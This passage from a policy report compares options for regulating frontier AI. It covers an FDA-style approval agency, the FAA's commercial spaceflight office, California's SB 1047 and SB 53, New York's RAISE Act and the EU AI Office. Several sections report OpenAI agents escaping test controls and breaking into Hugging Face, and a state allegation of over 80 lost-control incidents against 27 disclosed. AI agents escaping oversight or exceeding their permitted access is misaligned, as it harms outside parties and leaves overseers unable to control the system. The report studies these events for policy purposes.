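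Relying on industry fees would create a greater risk of regulatory capture in AI than in medicine. Hundreds of drug companies share the cost of the FDA's reviews, but a frontier AI agency might depend on only five or ten developers. Congress could reduce this risk by funding the agency from general taxes, or by setting the fees in law so that no developer could bargain over them.

### Would an FDA for AI work?

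Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch* that the government should vet the most powerful AI models before release, as it does medicines. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval for advanced models. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* cites a poll from January 2022, well before the current bills, in which 52% of respondents supported an FDA-like regulator to approve certain AI systems in advance.

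The main advantage of requiring approval is that it gives a company a strong reason to produce evidence. The AI Now Institute says that large technology companies often treat fines as an ordinary business expense. A drug company can't treat approval that way, because it can't sell the drug without it. But approval works well for drugs only because regulators know what the product is, agree on how to test it, and can keep it away from the public until they decide.

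Frontier AI meets the first condition poorly. A pill contains the same substance in every bottle, and its label states which disease it treats and at what dose. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and its developer can change its behavior or connect it to new tools after release. If every change needed approval, even small repairs could wait months, but if none did, a developer could get approval for one system and later sell a very different one. An agency could require a new review only when a change added a dangerous ability, but it would then need a reliable way to measure such abilities.

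Testing is a further obstacle. AI lacks agreed measures of the most serious risks, and even drug trials work best for fairly common effects. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, researchers can be about 95% confident that the true risk is below 1 in 1,000. A 1-in-1,000 risk might be acceptable for a cancer drug, but not for a model that could cause a trillion-dollar disaster. Developers can run far more tests on a model than doctors can run on patients, but even a million ordinary conversations might not reveal what a determined criminal could do with the model.

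The example of the two cancers also shows how much an AI regulator would have to guess. Mortality records help doctors estimate the harm from a bad drug and the good that a delayed one would have done, but officials have no comparable records for frontier AI.

Approval before sale would also come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer could have used that system. The 1962 law addressed a similar problem by giving the FDA power over human trials as well as sales. An AI agency might likewise need some authority over testing inside companies, which would make it more intrusive than one that only checked systems before launch. The agency still couldn't stop a foreign developer from publishing a model's weights, which anyone in the United States could then download.

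Libertarians' objections are not only practical. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies that politicians dislike, and that the risk is particularly high because AI can produce speech. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* instead appeals to the Trump administration's "try-first" approach, which lets companies experiment without first asking permission. Sexton also worries about arbitrary power, but thinks the lack of a formal process has already left too many decisions to the White House. A statute with published tests, written reasons and appeals to a court would reduce the risk of favoritism. Such tests would be much harder to write for AI than for medicines, though, and vague ones would leave officials with the discretion that Cato fears.

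Congress could instead copy the FDA's rule for starting human trials. A developer would send the agency its safety evidence and could release the model after 30 days unless officials objected and gave a reason. This would limit delay far better than an FDA drug review, which typically takes eight months even for a priority drug. But the agency would need enough experts to find a serious problem within the month, and Sexton considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic testing. With so few resources, an agency working under this rule would mostly err by letting dangerous models through, whereas requiring it to approve every model would mostly delay safe ones.

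## The US office that licenses commercial spaceflight

The FDA's powers grew over the decades, but Congress has deliberately limited those of the Office of Commercial Space Transportation, the part of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decides whether companies may launch rockets. The office's job is to protect people on the ground, and since 2004 the law has barred it from making most rules for the safety of people on board. It is a good test of whether a statute can keep a regulator's role small and whether a small regulator can still be a burden.

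### What the office may and may not do

In 1984, Congress gave the Department of Transportation authority over commercial launches and told it to both promote the industry and protect the public. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar pair of duties until Congress broke it up. In 1996, after a high-profile accident, Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation but left both the space office's duties in place.

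A company needs a licence for any launch in the United States, and American companies also need one to launch abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) describes five parts of the licensing decision. Officials assess the danger to the public, consult the military and the State Department, check the cargo, study the environmental effects and set the insurance the company must carry. They don't judge whether the mission will succeed, so a company may risk its own rocket and cargo if the wreckage is unlikely to hurt anyone.

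The insurance covers the largest loss that officials think a launch is reasonably likely to cause, up to $500 million for claims by outsiders. The government may pay claims above the insured amount, up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. Compulsory insurance for launches therefore works only with a cap and government support, even though the accidents involved are far smaller than the AI disasters that supporters of an agency fear.

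Passengers get a warning instead of a safety standard. The company must tell them in writing that they could die and that the government hasn't certified the vehicle as safe, and they must sign. This makes sense because passengers can decline to fly, while people living near the flight path have no such choice. An AI agency could likewise protect outsiders, such as Hugging Face in July 2026, and leave customers to judge the product for themselves.

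Some of the office's rules for protecting the public also protect passengers. For example, it requires breathable air and a way to put out fires because a crew that passed out might crash into a town. Officials could extend that reasoning to many other rules. But GAO's *Commercial Space Transportation* (2024) describes them deciding that the rules on crew training didn't apply to Blue Origin's New Shepard, because the vehicle mostly flies itself.

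A fatal accident in 2014 didn't widen the office's role either. Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up on a test flight, killing one crew member and injuring another. The 2004 law lets the FAA write safety rules for people on board after such an accident, but the FAA wrote none, and federal investigators didn't recommend any. This is a counterexample to the fear that every scare gives a regulator more power, although the death of a tourist might have caused more alarm.

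Congress could similarly prohibit an AI agency from involvement in specific subjects, such as bias or school lessons. In Dean Ball's story, the office had no authority over lessons, but no law expressly prohibited it from getting involved in them.

### Seven extensions

The 2004 law called for a "learning period" in which companies could develop their vehicles before the FAA wrote rules for passengers' safety. It was due to end on October 1, 2012, but the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) describes how it continued past that date.

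| Year of the law | New end date | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | October 1, 2015 | 3 years |
| 2015 | October 1, 2023 | 8 years |
| 2023 | January 1, 2024 | 3 months |
| 2023 | March 9, 2024 | 10 weeks |
| 2024 | May 11, 2024 | 9 weeks |
| 2024 | January 1, 2025 | 8 months |
| 2024 | January 1, 2028 | 3 years |

Congress put three of the short extensions in stopgap laws that kept government funding or aviation programs going, and the latest in the annual defense bill. Lawmakers could therefore prolong the moratorium without a separate vote on passenger safety.

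### What the industry learned

Congress hoped companies would gain experience and agree on voluntary safety standards, which the FAA could later use in its rules. In 2015 it asked for regular reports on their progress. ASTM International, which develops technical standards, set up a committee the next year. Before October 2023 the committee had published only one new standard specifically for the safety of people on board. It added three more that autumn. The FAA's industry advisers said companies made minimal use of the published standards.

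The FAA suggested that the moratorium was partly to blame, because regulations would have given companies a direction and a reason to agree. A 2015 law led the FAA to hire the RAND Corporation as an independent assessor. In 2023, RAND found that the moratorium had not in itself helped to produce standards or readiness for regulation, and recommended letting it lapse. RAND also criticized the FAA's measures of readiness as too vague and lacking targets, so nobody could say when the learning would be complete.

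The companies on the FAA's advisory committee all wanted to keep the learning period. The committee said the industry wouldn't be ready until flights were routine, which "could take decades". A SpaceX executive warned that early rules might freeze designs before engineers had found safer ones.

The flight record partly supports this caution. By May 2025, there had been only 51 commercial flights with people on board. No passenger had died, but one of the 36 suborbital flights had ended in catastrophe, a rate of 2.8%. With so few flights, the true rate could be from less than 0.1% to nearly 15%.

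Companies did learn about their own vehicles. All seven that GAO interviewed had taken or planned safety measures that the rules didn't require, such as backup systems for landing. But RAND found that companies were reluctant to share safety data for fear of helping competitors. As a result, much of what each company learned was unavailable to newcomers and officials.

The moratorium also slowed the regulator's preparation. Officials told GAO that they couldn't hire people for duties the office had no legal authority to carry out. Uncertainty about the end date delayed the office's voluntary safety guidance, which went nine years without an update. Winter and Bullock's plan for AI needs an agency to build expertise before it receives powers, so a statute that withheld rulemaking authority would have to authorize research and hiring explicitly.

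### Part 450

The office's older launch rules for disposable rockets were so detailed that they went out of date, while those for reusable rockets were so general that companies found them unclear. Critics find both of these faults in regulation. President Trump ordered a simpler system in 2018, and the FAA issued it in December 2020 as Part 450 of its space regulations.

Part 450 merged four sets of rules into one and lets a single licence cover many launches from several sites. It mostly sets the results a company must achieve instead of the methods it must use. For example, if a rocket strays off course, the expected number of casualties must be no more than 0.01, or one for every hundred such failures. A company can propose its own way of showing that it meets this limit.

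This freedom creates work, because officials have to judge each new method. Even the 0.01 limit confused applicants. Some thought it required two calculations and others only one, and the FAA's guidance didn't resolve this, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026).

Companies soon complained that the new system was worse than the old one. Dave Cavossa, president of the Commercial Spaceflight Federation, called it "substantially slower" in The Journal of Space Commerce's *Industry Critical of the FAA for Space Launch Licensing Delays*. He told Congress in 2024 that discussions before an application could last years and that licensing cost millions of dollars per mission. SpaceX's William Gerstenmaier had warned the Senate in 2023 that moving every older licence to Part 450 put the whole system "at risk of collapse".

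The licensing system did not collapse. In March 2026, the FAA announced that flight-ready operators had made the move. It had authorized a record 204 commercial launches and other space operations in 2025, according to Government Market News' *FAA seeks faster path for launch and reentry approvals* (2026).

The official review times also look reasonable. The law gives the FAA 180 days to decide on an application. By June 2025 it had granted eight licences under Part 450 and refused one, and only two of the eight had taken longer than the limit. The review for Blue Origin's large New Glenn rocket took 114 days.

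But the clock starts only when the FAA accepts an application, so it leaves out the compulsory consultation beforehand, which companies say takes months to years. Officials can also pause the clock if information is missing. SpaceNexus, a company that sells industry data, estimates that licensing a new vehicle or operator takes about 36 months, according to Government Market News. That estimate is much less reliable than the official figures, but they omit the consultation, which is the stage companies complain about most.

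A deadline for an AI agency would need to cover that early stage. One witness at a congressional hearing proposed a "chess clock" for launch licences, which would count time against whichever side was holding the application. This would show whether officials or companies were causing the delay.

### Too much power or too few people?

The space office is small, with a budget of about $42 million and 148 positions in 2025. The NRC's budget is about 23 times as large. The space office's workload has grown much faster than its staff. Licensed launches and reentries reached a record 113 in fiscal 2023, and the FAA expects to authorize 507 operations a year by 2036.

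GAO found that in eight of the previous nine years, the office had fewer employees than it was authorized to have. It competes with space companies for a small pool of experts, and training a new employee to review applications for flights with people on board can take two years. Officials said the shortage had made them cut back on the help they give companies before the companies apply, the stage Cavossa complained about. They also warned that they might start putting applications in a queue.

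Poor management contributed. In 2019 GAO recommended that the office measure its workload to determine how many staff it needed. The office still hadn't done so by November 2023.

Gerstenmaier complained about delays, but he also asked Congress to double the office's funding. Here a regulated company was pushing for a bigger agency budget, whereas Niskanen's theory predicts that officials will do so. SpaceX had good reason to want more staff at the office, since an FAA official said that 80% of the office's overtime went to SpaceX's work. Taxpayers would have paid for the extra staff, because the law barred the office from charging fees without Congress's permission. The FDA, by contrast, got fees and deadlines together.

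Hiring more people would not remove every delay. Officials would still have to consult other departments and study environmental effects, because the licence covers those subjects. The long discussions about safety methods result partly from staffing and partly from the rule itself. Part 450 gives officials wide discretion, and they need enough experts to use it quickly. A more detailed rule would require fewer experts but might soon be out of date.

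The companies blame the process, while FAA officials have blamed incomplete applications and everyone's inexperience with the new rule. In February 2025 the leaders of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (2025) asked GAO to examine the licensing system, particularly Part 450.

Understaffing can also make a regulator rely too heavily on the companies it oversees. Payload's *The GAO Calls for the FAA to Improve Its Mishap Investigation Process* reports that 50 of 433 launches between 2000 and January 2023 were mishaps. The FAA let the company lead every investigation. It estimated that investigating mishaps itself could take 10 to 20 times as long, and companies know their own rockets best. But an AI agency as thinly staffed as CAISI might have to rely on a developer's own account of an incident like the Hugging Face break-in.

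### The 2025 executive order

In August 2025 Trump ordered the Transportation Secretary to "reevaluate, amend, or rescind" Part 450, which his first administration had written to speed up launches. The office was losing experienced leaders that year. Its head was due to leave in the spring under a buyout program, and acting officials held all the posts directly below the deputy head.

The first large proposal came in July 2026. Pawlyk (2026) reports in *FAA seeks to ease environmental reviews for commercial space launches* that the administration blamed "red tape" for holding the country back in a new space race. The proposal would let the Secretary waive requirements under 13 federal laws, many of them on environmental review, after finding those requirements unnecessary for safety, property, national security or foreign policy. This would lighten the process but give the Secretary more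 discretion, so companies would depend more on one official's goodwill.

The FAA published three narrower proposals in November, with comments due by December 9. One would clarify the disputed 0.01 calculation. Another would simplify the safety analysis for spacecraft that make an uncontrolled return to Earth, saving an applicant about 60 hours of engineering work, worth $5,777. The third would let a company switch off its ability to abort a flight during one phase and restore it for a later phase.

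The FAA expects about 40 new applications over five years. Even if all 40 benefited, the first two changes would save companies less than $300,000 in total. That is far less than the millions per mission that Cavossa claimed, so either he exaggerated or most of the burden has other sources.

The administration is strongly committed to deregulation, but it seems to agree that these changes aren't enough, and it concluded that the office needed more staff. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space* also announced a hiring drive for the office and a major overhaul of the rules in 2027.

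### When an expiry date changes nothing

The moratorium on passenger-safety rules has a sunset clause, which ends a limit on the FAA rather than the FAA itself. If Congress does nothing, the FAA will be able to issue those rules from January 1, 2028. Companies that want to keep the limit need Congress to extend the moratorium each time it is due to expire, and so far Congress always has.

The expiry dates prompted a serious review by RAND, which recommended letting the moratorium lapse. Congress passed five of the seven extensions after that recommendation, and the latest one required no further reports. The same could happen with an AI agency. If large developers came to like rules that kept out newcomers, they could lobby for renewal every few years, and Congress could slip it into a spending bill.

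Lewis's finding that temporary agencies ended more often is more encouraging, and at the space office, one expiry date did work. The FAA let companies keep licences under its older rules for five years after Part 450 took effect, and those licences ended in March 2026 as planned. The replacement rules were already in place, and the office had agreed a timetable with each company.

Congress could similarly prepare for an AI agency's powers to expire. The law could state what evidence would justify renewing them, such as how many serious faults the agency had found and how long it had delayed models. Congress could also let the most burdensome powers expire separately, so that incident reporting continued after the power to hold back a model lapsed. Legislators could then end the delays and still have the information they would need to decide whether ending them was a mistake.

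## California and New York: AI laws with and without a new office

California and New York impose almost the same duties on the same few AI companies, but only New York has created an office to oversee them. The two laws are the closest thing to a direct comparison of AI rules with and without a new regulator, though both are too new to show whether New York's office will grow. The drafts of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never took effect, show which powers legislators considered giving a small AI regulator and whether opposition eased when they removed those powers.

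### SB 1047 and its shrinking regulator

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations and others of similar ability. Before training, a developer could certify that its model would not have hazardous capabilities. Otherwise, it had to meet a long list of safety requirements, including the ability to shut down every copy of the model.

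An early version of California's SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. The division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, published summaries of its findings and charged fees, which it could spend only if the legislature appropriated the money. It couldn't have imposed fines itself; the Attorney General would have had to sue for penalties. A spring 2024 draft on the legislation tracker LegiPlex required a company's chief technology officer to sign the certification under penalty of perjury.

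ITIF, a technology think tank, attacked the bill almost at once in *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts*. It described the division as a new enforcement authority that could seemingly hold developers liable for a felony if other people misused their models in ways nobody had predicted. That was an exaggeration, because the division had no power to prosecute and perjury requires the signer to know that the statement is false. An honest but mistaken forecast would not have been a crime.

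ITIF had a stronger case when it objected that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. It also pointed out that a developer who couldn't certify a model would have to follow all relevant guidance, including any the division issued. The division could therefore have added duties by publishing guidance, without another vote in the legislature.

In mid-2024, legislators placed the division under a new Board of Frontier Models but also strengthened it by letting it update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. According to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, the bill initially covered fine-tuned models if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, and the division could have replaced that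 number from January 2027. The bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuned models, which was the loophole that worried Dean Ball.

*All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) describes a final version of the bill that covered fine-tuning only if it cost more than $10 million. This version dropped the division and the criminal penalties for perjury, and it required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. It kept a nine-member board, which would have worked with the state's Government Operations Agency to update the compute thresholds, issue safety guidance and set standards for auditors.

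The board could not have licensed models. But the bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, leaving the Attorney General and the courts to decide what was unreasonable. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, that would have meant up to $20 million for a first offence and $60 million for a repeat.

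Abolishing the division did not win over the bill's main opponents. Google, Meta and OpenAI still argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, feared that the shutdown rule would scare people away from building on open models. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, thought the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to support such requirements. These objections were to the bill's duties and would apply whichever body enforced them. By contrast, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation", and some supporters complained that the amendments had watered it down.

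Governor Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024 also concerned its scope more than the proposed board. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to basic functions because it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and thought a state law might be justified if Congress didn't act. A bill that fully met his objections might have covered far more companies than SB 1047 did.

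### The law California passed instead

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts that Li helped lead for advice on regulating frontier models. Their California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, recommended that legislators focus on the risks AI adds beyond those of older technology, such as search engines. It favored public information about developers' safety practices, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection, and a system that requires developers to report serious incidents and allows users to do so. It cited the tobacco industry as a warning, because cigarette companies had hidden their own evidence that smoking causes cancer.

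Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted much of this advice. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill's approach as "very light-touch".

The law's heaviest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. It must summarize its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally. Frontier developers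 with less revenue must also report serious incidents, but their public reports need only basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses.

California sets no safety standard. Each large developer writes its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek a fine of up to $1 million if the developer breaks it. This keeps officials out of technical decisions but gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible. The law therefore depends on journalists, researchers and customers to notice weak frameworks and complain about them.

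Legislators made SB 53 much lighter before passing it. They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and reduced the maximum fine from $10 million. They also removed a provision letting the Attorney General change which developers the law covers. They dropped whistleblower protection for contractors, so an outside expert hired to test a model has less protection than an employee in charge of its risks. The experts had wanted outsiders to check developers' claims, and the amendments removed most of the ways to do that.

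Business groups still found the law burdensome. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complained that a company could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error, with no grace period to correct it. They considered quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that hackers might steal them. They also objected that the revenue test exempted small companies with dangerous models. The California Report had likewise advised against thresholds based on company size, but removing the revenue test would extend the main duties to more companies.

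Anthropic supported the bill, partly because it would turn practices that leading developers already followed into legal duties. If that is right, the law added little work for those companies and mainly prevented them from quietly dropping the practices.

### An emergency office as AI regulator

Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. The office must review developers' reports and may pass them to other officials. It can't inspect a company, fine it or delay a model, and it may write rules only to accept a similar federal reporting system as a substitute.

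The governor's 2026–27 budget gave the office 1,914 positions and $3 billion, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026). An office that large does not need AI work to justify its existence, so it is unlikely to produce the idle specialists in Ball's story. The greater danger is that nobody there will understand the reports well enough to recognize an important one.

Avoiding a new office seems to have saved California little or no money, though it did deny the staff a separate institution to defend. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) covers an earlier draft that would have sent the reports to the state's Department of Justice. The department expected to need eight staff, at a cost of about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that. Legislators then moved the reports to the emergency office, and the California Legislature's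 *SB 53* (2025) estimates costs "in the low millions of dollars annually" for that office alone. The Department of Technology might need hundreds of thousands of dollars more to review the law's definitions, and enforcement would cost extra.

The law may also miss the events officials could learn the most from. SB 53 probably did not require a report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. An incident counts if a catastrophic risk causes harm, or if a theft of model weights or a loss of control leads to death or injury. It also counts if a model deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in injured nobody and did little damage, so probably only the deception test could have applied, and whether it did is debatable. Legislators had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm, in response to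 industry objections. This spared companies some reports, but reports of near misses could warn the state before serious harm occurs.

The compute threshold may leave gaps as well. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has written that most of the company's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the law may not require public reports on them. But Anthropic was already publishing such reports before the law passed. The Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions by January 1, 2027.

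Very little is public about how SB 53 has worked in its first 11 months. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The emergency office does not have to publish its first summary of them until January 2027, when the Attorney General's first summary of whistleblowers' reports is also due. Both summaries will combine the reports and leave out the companies' names. A low number of reported incidents could mean that models were safe, that the definition of an incident was too narrow, or that companies did not report incidents.

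### Taking OpenAI to court

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July break-in under two older state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances (activities that interfere with rights the whole community shares). His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. He also accuses it of misleading the public about its safety practices.

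OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The spokesperson said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

The most useful evidence so far comes from the investigation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests. The company had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested this claim, and the gap may partly reflect different definitions of an incident. If the claim is accurate, voluntary disclosure left out about two-thirds of the incidents, as supporters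 of an agency would expect. But the state learned this through an ordinary law office, without an AI agency, which weakens the argument that only a specialized regulator can find out what happens inside a company.

The investigation was fairly quick. OpenAI announced the break-in on July 21, Bonta's office served a subpoena on September 30, and the lawsuit followed 47 days later, about 17 weeks after the announcement. But the investigation began only after a public scandal. If the law had required companies to report earlier incidents, an office that received those reports might have learned of some of them before the agents reached Hugging Face.

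Getting a result will take longer, possibly years in a complex case, and by then OpenAI may have replaced both the models and the testing systems in dispute. A judge can issue a temporary order before trial, but only with convincing evidence that it is necessary. OpenAI paused some training and changed its safeguards before Bonta sued. The prospect of legal trouble may have encouraged those changes, although public embarrassment and worried customers gave it other reasons.

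The size of any penalty is just as hard to predict. Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If the court found that each defendant committed 80 violations, one per incident, the total would be $400,000. If it found that each committed a million, one for every customer who saw misleading safety claims, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the practices in dispute.

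An order to change those practices could matter more than the money. A judge might require OpenAI to isolate its tests or accept outside monitoring for years. Such an order would be more burdensome than anything in SB 53, but it would bind only OpenAI, so its competitors could go on testing as before. OpenAI has complained about this problem with slowing down alone. Other developers would learn something from the ruling, but they would have to guess how another judge might apply it to different facts.

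Leaving AI to the courts burdens companies less than licensing in one way, because they don't have to wait for permission. It can burden them more in other ways, because "public nuisance" is a much vaguer standard than a deadline for filing a report, and a company can face many plaintiffs at once. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, including dangerous medical advice. The suit is also little evidence of how well SB 53 works, since Bonta could have brought these claims before the law existed.

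### New York's new office

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill also required developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

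Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 copied much of California's law, removed the annual audits, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The two states now require identical safety frameworks and model reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

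The main difference is that New York's law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that this gives the department direct authority over large AI developers that have nothing to do with finance. Critics could call this a regulator spreading beyond its original purpose, but the legislature chose it openly, as Congress did when it expanded the FDA's powers.

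The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amendments, gives the office several powers that California's emergency office lacks. From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the developer's addresses, contacts and main owners, and must be renewed every two years.

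The law bans companies from operating without a filing, but unlike a licensing law, it gives the office no power to reject a company because its models are unsafe. The requirement is much closer to the Filing Rule than to the Hold Rule. After a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, or about $365,000 a year. That is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the duty covers. New York's Attorney General must still sue for the larger fines.

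The office's power to write rules leaves more room for growth. It may consider requiring companies to report or publish more information to promote safety and transparency, such as what they did after an incident. It can recommend that the legislature change the 10^26 threshold, but it can't change the threshold itself. So the office could ask more of companies already covered, but it could not extend the law to the less powerful models used in schools or law firms. Ball feared both kinds of expansion, and New York's legislature ruled out the second, which would affect small companies.

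The law doesn't set the office's staff size or cap its budget. Large developers pay all its costs in proportional shares, as reactor owners pay most of the NRC's. As a rough guide, California estimates $2 million a year for eight staff. If New York's office cost the same and seven developers split the bill equally, each would pay about $286,000 a year. Even a fee ten times as large would be less than 0.6% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Developers would notice demands for new tests or sensitive documents far more than the fee.

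### Comparing the burdens

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Existing emergency office | New office in the financial regulator |
| Usual deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to add reporting duties | No | Yes |
| Who pays for oversight | State taxpayers | Large developers |
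| Maximum fine in a lawsuit under the law | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| First official summary of incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 |

At first, New York's law should add little paperwork for a company that already complies with California's. Suppose a developer releases six new frontier models in a year. California would require one framework, six model reports and four summaries of internal risk, for a total of 11 regular documents. The framework and model reports, which the developer publishes on its own website, should satisfy New York too. It would also have to send New York four summaries, which could be nearly the same as California's, and a disclosure statement every other year.

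The deadline for reporting incidents is a more substantial difference. California allows 15 days, while New York allows 72 hours from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Engineers in New York's system may therefore have to write a report while they are still trying to stop the problem, though the first report needs only a short description and they can correct it later. Business groups thought even 15 days might be too short to establish all the facts.

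New York also gives its officials slightly more say over routine matters. In California, a developer can choose a different reasonable schedule for its internal risk summaries by notifying the state, while in New York the office must agree to the change. A new office may gain influence through many small decisions like this.

The two laws so far give little support to the fear that states will create conflicting rules. New York amended its law to match California's, and both allow a federal reporting system to replace their own incident rules if it is at least roughly as strict. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's law, unlike California's, applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Most large developers will want customers there, so few are likely to be exempt. The laws could still diverge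 if New York's office uses its power to add requirements.

Nobody can yet measure the difference the office makes. California's law has produced no official incident figures, and New York's office has no enforcement record because its law hasn't taken effect. There is no official estimate of what either law costs the companies. Congress might override both laws before they produce much evidence.

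If the laws survive, the fees and the number of added reporting duties will be good early measures of whether New York's office is growing. It will be much harder to tell whether the office makes AI safer, because the same companies will follow both laws, usually with the same models and safety frameworks. Any improvement New York's officials bring about will therefore benefit Californians too.

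## The EU's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute

The European Union's AI Office has most of the powers that California and New York withheld from their officials. It can demand a developer's internal documents, test its models and, in extreme cases, have one withdrawn from the European market. The UK's AI Security Institute can do none of this, and examines only the models that developers agree to share. Governments set up the two bodies within a few months of each other, so it is useful to compare them as an AI body with legal powers and one without. But the Office could not enforce anything until August 2026, so its enforcement record is only four months long.

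### An office inside the Commission

The European Commission (2024) placed the AI Office inside its own department for digital policy, under that department's annual plan, rather than making it an independent agency. The Office therefore has to compete with other digital work for money and staff. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, it both enforces the law and promotes the use of AI in industry, health and science.

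In July 2026 the Office had 145 staff, almost the same as the American space office's 148 positions. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, so about half worked on other things. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation from the policy group Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

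The Office wants the 38 new staff for duties that legislators voted for in 2024, and it would still be far smaller than the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Critics could still call this the growth they predicted. If the posts are approved, the main thing to watch will be whether the staff gain new powers.

### What the makers of models must do

Most of the EU's AI Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. National authorities enforce most of these rules on "high-risk" uses, which affect employers, banks and hospitals. The AI Office mainly enforces a much shorter set of duties for companies that make general-purpose models.

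Any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, must keep technical documentation and give information to businesses that build products on the model. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the material it used for training.

The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has it if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but doesn't need permission to release it.

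The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold itself, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. It can also add a model below the threshold. Dean Ball feared this kind of flexibility in California's SB 1047. European politicians can veto a change, but they have to organize to do so, whereas in California nothing changes until the legislature acts.

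A code of practice translates the duties into detailed steps. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The code is voluntary, but officials can make it quite hard to decline. Christoph notes that the Commission promises signatories more trust and tells other companies to expect more requests for information.

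### Four months of enforcement

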